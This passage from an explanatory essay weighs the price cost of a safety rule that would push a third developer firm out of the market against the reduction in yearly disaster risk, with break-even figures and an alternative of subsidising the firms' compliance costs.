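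The public would gain much more if the government paid all three firms' compliance costs. The subsidy would cost $360 million a year, the third firm would stay and prices would not rise. With the same reduction in risk, the public's net gain would be about $39.6 billion. In practice, officials would not know exactly which firm was close to leaving, and firms would exaggerate their costs, but even a subsidy ten times as large would cost far less than losing the third firm.

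The one serious safety argument for preferring two firms is that a third developer could also cause accidents and may push the others to race. On these figures, its absence would have to lower the yearly chance of disaster by another 2.8 points to justify the higher prices.

Nobody can measure such changes directly, but they can't be larger than the starting probability. If the yearly chance of the $1 trillion disaster is 2%, no rule can lower it by 2.9 points, so this one fails the harder test even if it works perfectly. If the rule would prevent a quarter of such disasters, it meets that test only if the yearly chance without it is at least 11.5%, or about 1.2% if the damage would be $10 trillion. Two people can therefore agree about how a rule affects competition and still disagree about whether to adopt it, because one thinks the danger is ten times as great.

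The judgment also depends on how long the effects last. Suppose the rule reduces risk for three years, until better safeguards make it unnecessary, but no firm replaces the third one for ten. Buyers then lose $288 billion over the ten years, and to break even the rule must reduce risk by 9.6 points in each of the three years, instead of 2.9.
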